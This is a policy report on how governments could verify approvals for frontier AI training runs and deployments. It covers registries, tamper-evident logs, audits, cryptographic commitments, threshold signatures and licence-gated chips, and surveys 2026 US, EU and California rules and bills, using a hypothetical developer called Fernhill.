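# Verifying AI development approvals with audits, registries and cryptographic logs

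## What has to be verified, and which rules exist today

An approval regime for artificial intelligence (AI) requires a developer to get permission from a regulator, or another agreed body, before taking a defined step. That step might be starting a large training run, in which thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, compute for weeks or months to produce a new model. It might also be using that model inside the company for the first time. The permission is of little use unless someone can check afterwards that the developer asked for it when required and kept to what it covered.

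In *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes verification as the problem of showing one actor that another is complying with rules both have agreed to. It says an ideal scheme would also protect both sides' most important secrets. Much of the difficulty comes from that condition. Much of the rest comes from the nature of computing, since a human inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing without an array of special tools.

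In a hypothetical case, a developer called Fernhill wants to train a model on 40,000 accelerators for 90 days, or 86.4 million accelerator-hours. If each chip sustains 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, the run will total about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, or FLOP, the unit engineers and legislators use to measure training runs. Fernhill sends the regulator an approval request with these figures, the data centre's address and a description of the model.

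### Correctness and completeness

The regulator has to check whether declarations are both correct and complete. Let D be the set of declarations and A the set of activities that the rules cover. The declarations are correct if every member of D is true. For Fernhill, this includes checking whether the run used 40,000 accelerators, in that building, for 90 days. The declarations are complete if every member of A has a matching member in D. Even if every line of Fernhill's request is true, the regulator could still have a badly wrong picture, because Fernhill might own another data centre where a second large model is in training and have filed nothing about it.

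Correctness and completeness call for different evidence. An auditor can test correctness by sampling. If 5 per cent of a long list of declarations are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one false declaration. But no sample from the list can reveal a run that was left off it. To test completeness, the auditor has to start with evidence that the developer did not select, such as chip sales or electricity use. Financial auditors likewise trace recorded sales back to the paperwork to catch invented income, and trace suppliers' invoices forward to the ledger to catch hidden debts.

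Completeness is much the harder of the two, because the auditor is looking for something whose existence is itself in doubt.

### What a registry, a log and an audit contribute

A registry is an official record of the developers, data centres, chips, models and training runs that the rules cover. It gives the regulator a total to check requests against. If the registry lists 100,000 accelerators for Fernhill and Fernhill's requests account for 40,000, the regulator knows to ask about the other 60,000. But a registry entry is only a statement by whoever filed it, and it doesn't show how the chips are used. The same chips can train an approved model in March and an unapproved one in July. An official with access to the database can also change an entry later without leaving a trace.

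A transparency log addresses that last weakness. It is a list to which the operator can only add, built so that anyone who checks it can detect a later deletion or change. Its main use is to establish the order of events. If the log dates Fernhill's request to 3 March and the accelerators began work on 20 February, then Fernhill started without permission, and nobody can change the logged date later without risking detection. The log does not protect against a request that was false when Fernhill filed it, because it preserves entries whether or not they are true.

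Unlike a list of records, an audit can check a developer's declarations against what actually happened. Auditors read workload records, question staff, enter the data centre and compare what they find with what the developer declared. However, they rely on the developer for records of past events. If Fernhill used 60,000 accelerators and no log existed, someone could change the number in its request to 60,000 and backdate it before the auditors arrived. The documents would all match, and Fernhill would pass. If the original request had been logged, the same auditors with the same access would have caught the mismatch.

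### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Cryptographic tools can make later changes to a document detectable. Using Fernhill's request as an example, the ideas behind these tools are simple to follow.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. With SHA-256, one of the most common hash functions, the hash is 64 characters long. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so capitalizing one letter changes the whole result. In practice, nobody can find a second file with the same hash. If the regulator holds the hash of Fernhill's request, Fernhill cannot later change 40,000 to 60,000 without being detected, because the edited file would no longer match.

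A digital signature ties the request to its author. Fernhill keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature on the request. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. Fernhill cannot disown the request afterwards unless it claims that someone stole the key.

A commitment fixes a document's content without revealing it, which matters if the log is public and the request contains trade secrets. A plain hash would not be enough, because a rival who knows everything in the request except the number of chips can hash the text with each plausible number and see which version matches. Fernhill therefore draws a long random value r, joins it to the request m, and publishes c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Without r, the rival cannot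 test its guesses. Fernhill later gives the auditors r and m, and they recompute the hash and compare it with c. Cryptographers call such a scheme hiding, because c reveals nothing useful about m, and binding, because Fernhill cannot produce a different m that fits the same c.

None of this shows whether the request was true. If Fernhill understated its chip count on the first day, the commitment preserves the false figure. The signed false statement is of some use to a prosecutor, but only once someone finds out that it is false. A commitment also doesn't prove when it was made, so someone other than Fernhill must have recorded when c appeared.

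### Who is checking whom

How much evidence is enough depends on who needs convincing. The easiest case is a company facing its own regulator, which can have legal powers to demand documents and impose fines. The company worries mostly about leaks to competitors. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, judges existing confidential computing technology probably good enough here. This feature of recent accelerators, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, lets a machine run code on private data while shielding the data from view. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated how several organisations could inspect a piece of code and then run it on private data that each wanted to keep from the others.

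Rival companies have no such powers over one another. A firm that delays a training run to await approval wants to know that its competitors are waiting too, but it will not let them inspect its own records in exchange. Each side fears that the other would learn the insights that give it an advantage. The checking can be done by an outsider both sides trust, or by code both have read. Harack argues for code because people can inspect it down to the byte and write it to retain and transmit only what the job requires, which nobody can guarantee of a human inspector.

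Rival states have no common court, and their intelligence services might attack the verification equipment itself. Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on today's confidential computing to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. In the alternative Harack describes, the state under inspection runs its computations on hardware that issues a commitment to each piece of work. It later brings the underlying data to a highly secure data centre that both states oversee, where machines confirm that the data match the commitments and then run the agreed tests. The inspecting state also has secrets to protect, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and a developer that has seen the test can prepare a model to pass it. Harack expects a fuller system of this sort to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking, so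 a design that satisfies a domestic regulator in 2026 would not necessarily support a treaty.

### From audit trails to approvals

The idea of keeping evidence about AI development for outsiders to check predates the current laws. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed that outsiders could not hold companies to the ethics principles they had adopted. They proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine. They pointed out that passengers board aircraft because of the technology, norms and laws behind airline safety, not because of the manufacturer's publicity.

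The 2020 proposal made ten recommendations, including that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. An audit trail records critical information about how developers built and deployed a system. One question motivating the proposal was how a regulator could trace the steps that led to a self-driving car accident. Another, closer to the present problem, was how a developer could verify that its competitors follow best practice rather than cut corners. The proposal also recommended research into third-party auditing, and that at least one laboratory estimate in great detail the computing power used for a single project. It was a plan for accountability after the fact and did not include an approval to compare the audit trail with. It acknowledged that verification would not make development responsible without bodies able to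 act on the results.

CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, and governments met for the first AI Safety Summit. Political support for licensing later fell, and lawmakers settled on the lighter demand that developers write and publish their own safety frameworks.

### The law in December 2026

No current rule in the European Union, in California or at the US federal level requires a developer to get approval before training a model, so Fernhill could start its run tomorrow. The existing rules require notice, publication and reports, and in the United States they also involve some informal negotiation over release.

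The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a register of training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Fernhill's run would use about 31 times that amount. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it, but does not need the Commission's approval to go ahead with the run. Since companies allocate computing power well in advance, the notice can be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

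California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI companies to report safety standards and catastrophic risks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025). The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not require an outside audit that would expose them.

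Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. The law lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold most of the expertise, and has them disclose the evidence behind it so that government bodies can test their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This approach provides information for later laws, but it doesn't require an official to decide whether a training run may begin.

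Federal policy is harder to describe because practice no longer matches the text. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026). National security agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. Developers could then voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model falls within the scheme, according to *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026).

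Nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing models, according to the clause quoted by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. That is narrower than Defense One's report that the order forbids agencies to impose licensing. Legal analysis at Just Security suggests that the president had little choice, since a compulsory scheme would have required an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

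Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The legal basis looks weak. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, but the Harvard Law Review blog's analysis finds that theory a strained fit. A Biden-era rule would have listed model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, separately, but the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

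The more serious defect for verification is that the decision rested on no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger, as Transformer pointed out in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards, which apparently prompted the decision. An auditor can only check conduct against a rule that already exists, and here there was none. The government has since completed a framework for reviewing models but declined to make it public, as the Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). All of this concerns the release of models, and neither the order nor the export controls required anyone to seek permission for a training run.

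### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals, none of which is law, would put federal oversight on a statutory basis. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three include a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a power to block dangerous models. The proposals differ on who does the checking and whether a developer must wait for an answer.

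| Proposal | Approval | Registration | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | None required; emergency orders can suspend development, internal use or release (July text) | Large developers register, and the regulator keeps a public list (July text) | Annual audit (July text); independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Required before release | None in Hashim and colleagues' account | Independent verification organisations |
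| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Testing before internal or external deployment; the Commerce Secretary can block release | None in Hashim and colleagues' account | Government evaluators inside companies |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the July version. Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to register themselves and undergo a yearly audit. The summary mentions no register of chips or individual runs, so the list of developers would be of limited help to an auditor looking for an undeclared run. The Commerce Secretary could halt development on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for 45 days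 and then for 90, and would have to justify the order. This power applies to work already under way, and Fernhill would not need approval before starting.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is the only one of the three that sets up a full licensing regime. Under the Act, Fernhill could train its model without a licence but would need one to release it. By then, Fernhill might have been using the model internally for months.

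The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs presented its outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describing it as a set of minimum standards that states could add to, with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Under a discussion draft released in early December, government evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff put it to use, and the model would have to meet government standards. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require developers to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to directly address pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given capability.

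Even this falls short of requiring permission before any large run starts, and most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. But a limit on inputs raises the same problem of evidence as an approval. CAISI could enforce a cap on Fernhill's computing power only if it could count all the computing power Fernhill used, including any it had not declared.

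## Deciding which steps need approval and what a request must contain

An approval rule needs a trigger, an event or measurement that obliges the developer to ask permission. The trigger should come early enough for a refusal to matter, and ignoring it should leave evidence. Current laws, bills and proposals contain five candidates, which differ a good deal on both criteria.

To compare them, suppose Fernhill has dropped its plan for a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and now plans one of 10^26 FLOP. It will use 50,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. Together they perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP a second, so the run takes 5 million seconds (about 58 days) and uses about 69 million accelerator-hours. If the other 50,000 accelerators are of the same type, they could complete a second run of the same size in those 58 days.

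| Trigger | When the developer must ask | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before a run above a set number of FLOP | Chip, power and workload records that imply a larger total than the developer declared |
| Measured capability | When a model reaches a set score | A test result above the limit with no matching approval |
| Share of compute spent on capability research | Before the share passes a cap | Records of what every accelerator did, sorted by purpose |
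| Internal use of a new model | Before staff or AI agents put it to work | Access records dated before the approval |
| Public release | Before outsiders can use it | The product itself, compared with the approved model |

### Training compute

A developer can calculate training compute before a run begins, and the run leaves physical traces. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud providers already record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use for commercial purposes. If Fernhill's accelerators stay busy for 80 days instead of 58, an auditor with these records can work out that the run exceeded its compute budget by about 38 per cent. However, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, and Ansari finds that none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

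The weak point is the link between compute and capability. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further remark that many used "considerably less" and adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of capabilities.

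If the law had required approval for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold California uses for its reporting duties, Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models without approval. Fernhill's run, at exactly 10^26 FLOP, would not need approval either. A reply to backslashN's post points out that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could have used more. A 10^26 threshold might therefore still cover the largest models, but it would miss capable models just below it.

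The obvious fix is to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as in the EU. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. He puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His concern about cost is reasonable, but Kaplan's figure of "under 10^26" weakens the case for a much higher threshold, since many leading models are evidently far below 10^27. The figure doesn't show how many models also fall under 10^25, so even that threshold may be too high.

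A low threshold also leaves less time to act. Fernhill's 50,000 accelerators would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than six days. A notice like the EU's, which can arrive two weeks after a model meets the threshold, could reach the regulator after a run of that size had finished. An approval rule therefore has to apply before training starts, based on the total compute planned for the run.

Even a well-placed compute threshold can miss gains in a model's capability. Ansari summarises earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how this can happen. Further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, which would take under 14 hours on Fernhill's chips. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce what a larger one does. A company could train a large "teacher" above the threshold, never release it, and sell a "student" that falls below.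 A developer can also enlarge a model after its first training, or spend more compute each time the model answers a question.

A rule about training would still cover Fernhill's own teacher model, because the teacher's training run exceeds the threshold whether or not Fernhill releases the model. Distillation is a more serious gap if the rule applies only to released models or if the teacher belongs to someone else.

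The regulator could count compute over a model's whole history. If Fernhill later added 10^24 FLOP of training to its finished model, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26, and even this small update would need permission. Also counting the compute used to train teacher models is harder to defend. A university that trained a small model on a commercial chatbot's answers would have to add the chatbot's entire total to its own and file as if it were a frontier laboratory. Counting a teacher's compute only when the same company owns both models seems a tolerable compromise, though the rule would not cover distillation from a competitor's model.

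A compute limit on single training runs also does little to restrict research into better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow such progress dramatically. Each new method then lets developers do more without exceeding the legal limit.

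Compute is therefore a better test of who must file a request than of who is dangerous. A low compute threshold, with a short form for smaller runs, would answer part of Sacks's objection. The regulator could reserve the long review for cases where other evidence warrants it.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger is closer to what the regulator cares about. Its main difficulty is timing, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A test result can justify withholding permission for the next step, such as further training or internal use, but it comes too late to prevent the run that produced the model.

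Pretraining loss is a partial exception. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. At each point in a test text, the model assigns some probability p to the fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

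Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Fernhill could therefore state its expected loss in the request, and an auditor could test copies of the model saved during the run. A copy that beat the forecast by a wide margin would be a reason to pause.

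But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A developer could therefore add much of the capability that worries the regulator without changing the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but considers it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for so much of the acceleration.

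Tests of finished models avoid that defect, but the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, according to METR's latest review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A legal limit defined by a test score would become less reliable just as models approached it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a combined index that includes some private benchmarks, which would make it harder for a developer to train for the test. The think tank IFP would set thresholds for particular kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks, and crossing one would bring incentives to move resources elsewhere. This seems a better use of capability measurements than using a single score to decide who may train a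 model.

### Share of compute spent on capability research

A regulator could limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable, instead of judging one run at a time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and uses most of the freed compute to serve customers. The evidence would come from audited reports of what all the company's accelerators did, called verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD).

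The hard part is defining capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still slows progress when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything a company does would satisfy both conditions but leave no protected compute for safety research or customers. They therefore accept a fuzzier boundary and lean towards counting doubtful cases. Lifland and Halstead's August proposal avoids part of the problem by setting minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for serving outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so auditors could check publication instead of judging each project's purpose.

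The averaging period matters as much as the definition. Fernhill's run would take 50 per cent of the company's accelerators for 58 days, which averages about 32 per cent over the quarter in which it falls and 8 per cent over a full year. If Fernhill did no other capability research that year, it would break a 15 per cent cap measured quarterly but comply with one measured annually. A cap is also hard to enforce through approvals, because a company can break it through thousands of small experiments that nobody would think to submit individually. It works better as a condition on the whole company, alongside approvals for large runs.

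### Internal use and release

Public release is the easiest trigger to police, because customers, journalists and rivals all notice a new model. An auditor can then compare the hash of the weights in use with the hash the regulator approved. But, as with the MONITOR Act's licence, the developer may use the model internally for months before release. During that time, staff could use it to build the next model, and thieves could steal it. Testing before release also gives only a partial picture of what users will be able to do. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* examines the shift from spending compute on pretraining to spending it on running models. An approval might therefore have to specify how much compute the developer may spend on each answer, as well as which model it may release.

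An internal-use trigger applies before most of that can happen, and one form of it is a waiting period. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) define a lag of X months as a rule that lets a company do AI research only with models that are at least X months old or no more capable than models of that age. They judge caps on AI R&D compute to be about as good as lags or slightly better. They would combine the two if politics allowed, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

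California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, contains both a waiting period and a cap, but does not yet specify the length of the wait or the size of the cap. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain that the waiting period would start from the developer's last change to a model's weights. This covers further training, but even a small safety fix would restart the clock. Lifland and colleagues support the bill, and their main worry is that it exempts models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less. A new model below that threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that would be available after a wait of several months, so companies could use small new models for their research and lose little.

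Evidence that a company broke an internal-use rule would come from access records. If Fernhill finished its model on 28 April and received approval for internal use on 1 August, no research job should have used the model in May. But the records cover only the machines that keep them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a delay on internal use requires an account of the company's compute, because a developer could run the forbidden model on accelerators that nobody effectively monitors. SB 27 would not require independent verification of companies' compute reports until October 2028, 18 months after its limits begin.

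The most workable arrangement for Fernhill would require two approvals before release. The first would cover any run expected to bring a model's total compute above 10^25 FLOP. The second would cover internal use and would be based on tests of the finished model instead of the forecasts in the first request. A further check at release could focus on safeguards against misuse by the public.

### The request form

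The form for the first approval should let an auditor compare each entry with evidence from somewhere else. Fernhill's might look like this.

| Field | Fernhill's entry | What an auditor could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Legal name, parent company and a responsible officer, who signs | Company records and the registry |
| Sites | Address and owner of every data centre used, including rented space | Leases, power bills and a visit |
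| Registered chips | Registry numbers of 50,000 accelerators | The registry and the serial numbers in the racks |
| Compute budget | 10^26 FLOP, or 69.4 million accelerator-hours at 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second | Workload records and measured speed |
| Dates | Start on 1 March 2027, expected end on 28 April, latest end on 31 May | Workload and power records |
| Code and data | Hash of the training code and hash of the list of data files | The files themselves |
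| Safety case | The argument and evidence that the run is acceptably safe | Tests, interviews and expert review |
| Stopping conditions | Events that oblige Fernhill to halt | Alerts and test results during the run |

The compute budget needs to be stated in both FLOP and accelerator-hours. If Fernhill's engineers improve their software so that each accelerator sustains 5 × 10^14 FLOP a second, the run will reach 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP in the planned 69.4 million accelerator-hours. That is a quarter over budget, and a regulator who counted only hours would miss it. If each accelerator sustains only 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP a second, the run will need about 66 days and 79 million accelerator-hours to reach the budgeted 10^26 FLOP. The latest end date allows for a run of that length, but Fernhill would still have to ask for more hours.

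The data list gives the name, size and hash of each file. If Fernhill wants to keep the list confidential, it can submit a cryptographic commitment to the list instead. Either way, the regulator cannot tell whether the data are suitable until someone opens the files.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. For Fernhill it would cover the model's predicted capabilities, the security of its weights and the plan for monitoring it during training. Under Lifland and Halstead's August proposal, independent assessors would eventually judge whether each company stays below a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. In principle this is the most direct rule, since it would reward a company for choosing a safer method. Lifland and Halstead concede that the judgement is subjective and that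 a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it. Because there is no agreed way to calculate this risk, a regulator would be wise to treat the estimate as one input and rely more on specific conditions for stopping.

Those conditions should name something measurable and the person who must act on it. Fernhill could commit to stopping training if it reached 10^26 FLOP, the loss fell below a stated value, a saved copy of the model passed a test for dangerous skills, or someone stole the weights. Engineers routinely save copies during training, so a halt delays the work but does not destroy it.

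### Changes, deadlines and silence

Long runs rarely go exactly to plan. Fernhill would spend much of the 58 days waiting if every replaced chip needed a decision, but if no change needed one, it could win approval for one model and train another. One solution is to let Fernhill make minor changes by giving notice, including fixing bugs and replacing a broken accelerator with another registered one at the same site. A larger budget, a new site, different kinds of data or a weaker stopping condition would need a decision first. The regulator should add up the small changes, because ten successive increases of 2 per cent raise a budget by 22 per cent. Each notice would include new hashes and go into the same tamper-evident log as the request.

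Approvals should also expire. Fernhill might have 60 days to start the run before it had to apply again. This prevents companies from stockpiling permissions granted under old safety standards. Once the run began, permission would end when it used up its budget, reached its latest end date or met a stopping condition, whichever came first.

If the regulator refuses, it should give written reasons, and Fernhill should be able to appeal to a body that took no part in the decision. The run would have to stay stopped during the appeal, or appealing would become a way to train without permission. A deadline for deciding the appeal, perhaps 30 days, is therefore important. The same rules should apply when a regulator withdraws an approval partway through a run.

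A developer that sees a danger should stop work first and file the paperwork afterwards. Urgent requests to start work are harder to handle, because a company can describe almost any deadline as an emergency. A duty official could grant a provisional permit for a small part of the computing budget, say 1 per cent, while the full panel reviews the request. For Fernhill, that would allow about 14 hours of work on all 50,000 accelerators, enough to begin fixing a serious flaw in an existing model but far too little to train a large new one.

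The rules should also specify what happens if the regulator does not answer a request. In the United States, a company may start a clinical trial of a new drug 30 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration unless the agency objects, but it needs the agency's express approval to sell the drug. Treating silence as consent protects applicants from neglect, but an agency that is understaffed or that attackers have knocked offline would then approve every request by default. Treating silence as refusal lets officials block a project without defending their decision.

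Thirty days without an answer would hold up 36 million accelerator-hours of work on Fernhill's run, more than half the total, although the company could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime. A short-form request for a small run could reasonably count as approved if no one answers within a fixed time. For a run like Fernhill's, silence should never count as approval, and a request that isn't answered by the deadline should go to a second body with its own deadline.

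### Approval by several signatories

A single regulator with a single private key is a weak point in any of these arrangements. Someone who steals the key can approve anything, and nobody can approve anything while the only person able to use it is away. A threshold signature divides the power to sign among n parties so that any t of them, but no fewer, can produce a valid signature.

The usual method hides the private key in a curve. For a threshold of three, the key is the height at zero of a random parabola, and each of five signatories gets one other point on it. Three points determine a parabola, so any three signatories hold enough information to find the key. Two points fit a different parabola for every possible height at zero, so two signatories learn nothing about the key. Real systems do the same calculation with remainders after division by a very large prime number. To sign,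 each signatory computes a partial signature from its own point, and software combines three of these into one signature, without reassembling the key. Anyone can check the result against a single public key. The signatories can also generate their points jointly, so nobody ever sees the whole private key.

Suppose five agencies must consider Fernhill's request and each is available 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five are available is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. The chance that at least three are available is the sum of the chances for three, four and five:

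10(0.95)^3(0.05)^2 + 5(0.95)^4(0.05) + (0.95)^5 ≈ 0.999

| Signatures required | Chance that enough agencies are available | Must collude to forge an approval | Must collude to block an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 5 | 1 |

If an approval needs t of n signatures, any t signatories can forge one and any n − t + 1 can block one. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so requiring one more signature means that forgery takes one more signatory and blocking takes one fewer. For a domestic regulator, three of five looks like the best choice. Two rival states might choose differently. If each controls two of the five seats and a neutral party holds the fifth, requiring three signatures lets one state and the neutral party outvote the other state, while requiring four gives each state a veto.

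The availability figures are too high if the agencies share a building, a software supplier or a public holiday, because one event could make several unavailable at once. Many threshold schemes produce a signature that does not reveal who took part. This helps signatories who fear pressure, but it also means a court cannot tell from the signature who approved a dangerous run. A separate signed record of each agency's vote would provide that information.

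### Chips that require a licence

Requiring a signed approval does not physically stop Fernhill from ignoring a refusal. Several researchers have therefore proposed accelerators that work at full capacity only with a valid digital licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three components: a licence that allows a set amount of work, a meter on the chip that counts the work done, and a throttle that slows the chip or shuts it down when the allowance runs out. Intel already uses a similar commercial model, selling processors on which customers pay for a licence to unlock certain functions.

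To recognise a genuine licence, the chip checks its signature using the issuer's public key, which is stored in memory that nobody can alter. The licence names one chip by its device number, so the owner cannot use it on other chips. It also carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used, so old licences cannot be reused. All this works only if the owner cannot tamper with the meter, the memory or the throttle. O'Gara and colleagues treat resistance to tampering as a major open problem, because the owner has physical possession of the chip.

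With a threshold signature, the chip would need only one public key however many agencies took part. Fernhill's full budget works out at 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1,390 hours, for each accelerator. The issuer could grant all of it at the start or a week's worth at a time. Weekly renewal would let the agencies halt the run by withholding the next licence, and would take nine rounds and 450,000 individual licences. If the agencies had only one chance to sign in each round, Fernhill would get through all nine about 99 per cent of the time with three of five signatures required, but only about 10 per cent of the time with all five required. A few days' grace would improve those odds but make an emergency stop slower.

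A licence limits how much a chip computes but does little to control what it computes. Fernhill could obtain licences for its approved run and use them for a different model of the same size.

Ansari lists several proposals for giving multiple parties control over the start of a training run, and compares the idea to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. In some versions every party must sign, while in one a majority of a defined group of governments would be enough. According to Ansari, no prototype existed as of April 2026. Designers still had to settle who would hold the keys, who would choose the signatories, how much delay signing would add, and what should happen if a signatory does not respond. On a chip that needs a licence, a signatory's silence would always amount to a refusal. Five agencies could use ordinary software today to put a threshold signature on Fernhill's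 approval, but the accelerators Fernhill already owns would run without it.

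## Setting up a registry of developers, chips and training runs

Fernhill's approval request identifies 50,000 accelerators by registry number. The numbers are useful only if someone recorded those chips before Fernhill applied and has kept the record up to date. The registry therefore has to exist well before the first approval. Tracking the chips is the hardest part of running it.

### How the entries fit together

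Five kinds of entry would cover Fernhill's application, assuming all 100,000 of its accelerators are in one data centre.

| Entry | Fernhill's record | Points to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | D-17: legal name, ultimate owners, responsible officer | None | Establishes who answers for a breach |
| Site | S-42: address, operator, power capacity | D-17 | Tells auditors where to go and how much computing the building can support |
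| Chip | C-1 to C-100000: serial number, public key, owner, status | D-17 and S-42 | Gives the total that Fernhill has to account for |
| Run | R-9: dates and a budget of 10^26 FLOP | Approval A-3, S-42 and 50,000 chip entries | Fixes what the approval covers |
| Model | M-5: hash of the finished weights | R-9 | Lets an auditor trace a model in use back to its run |

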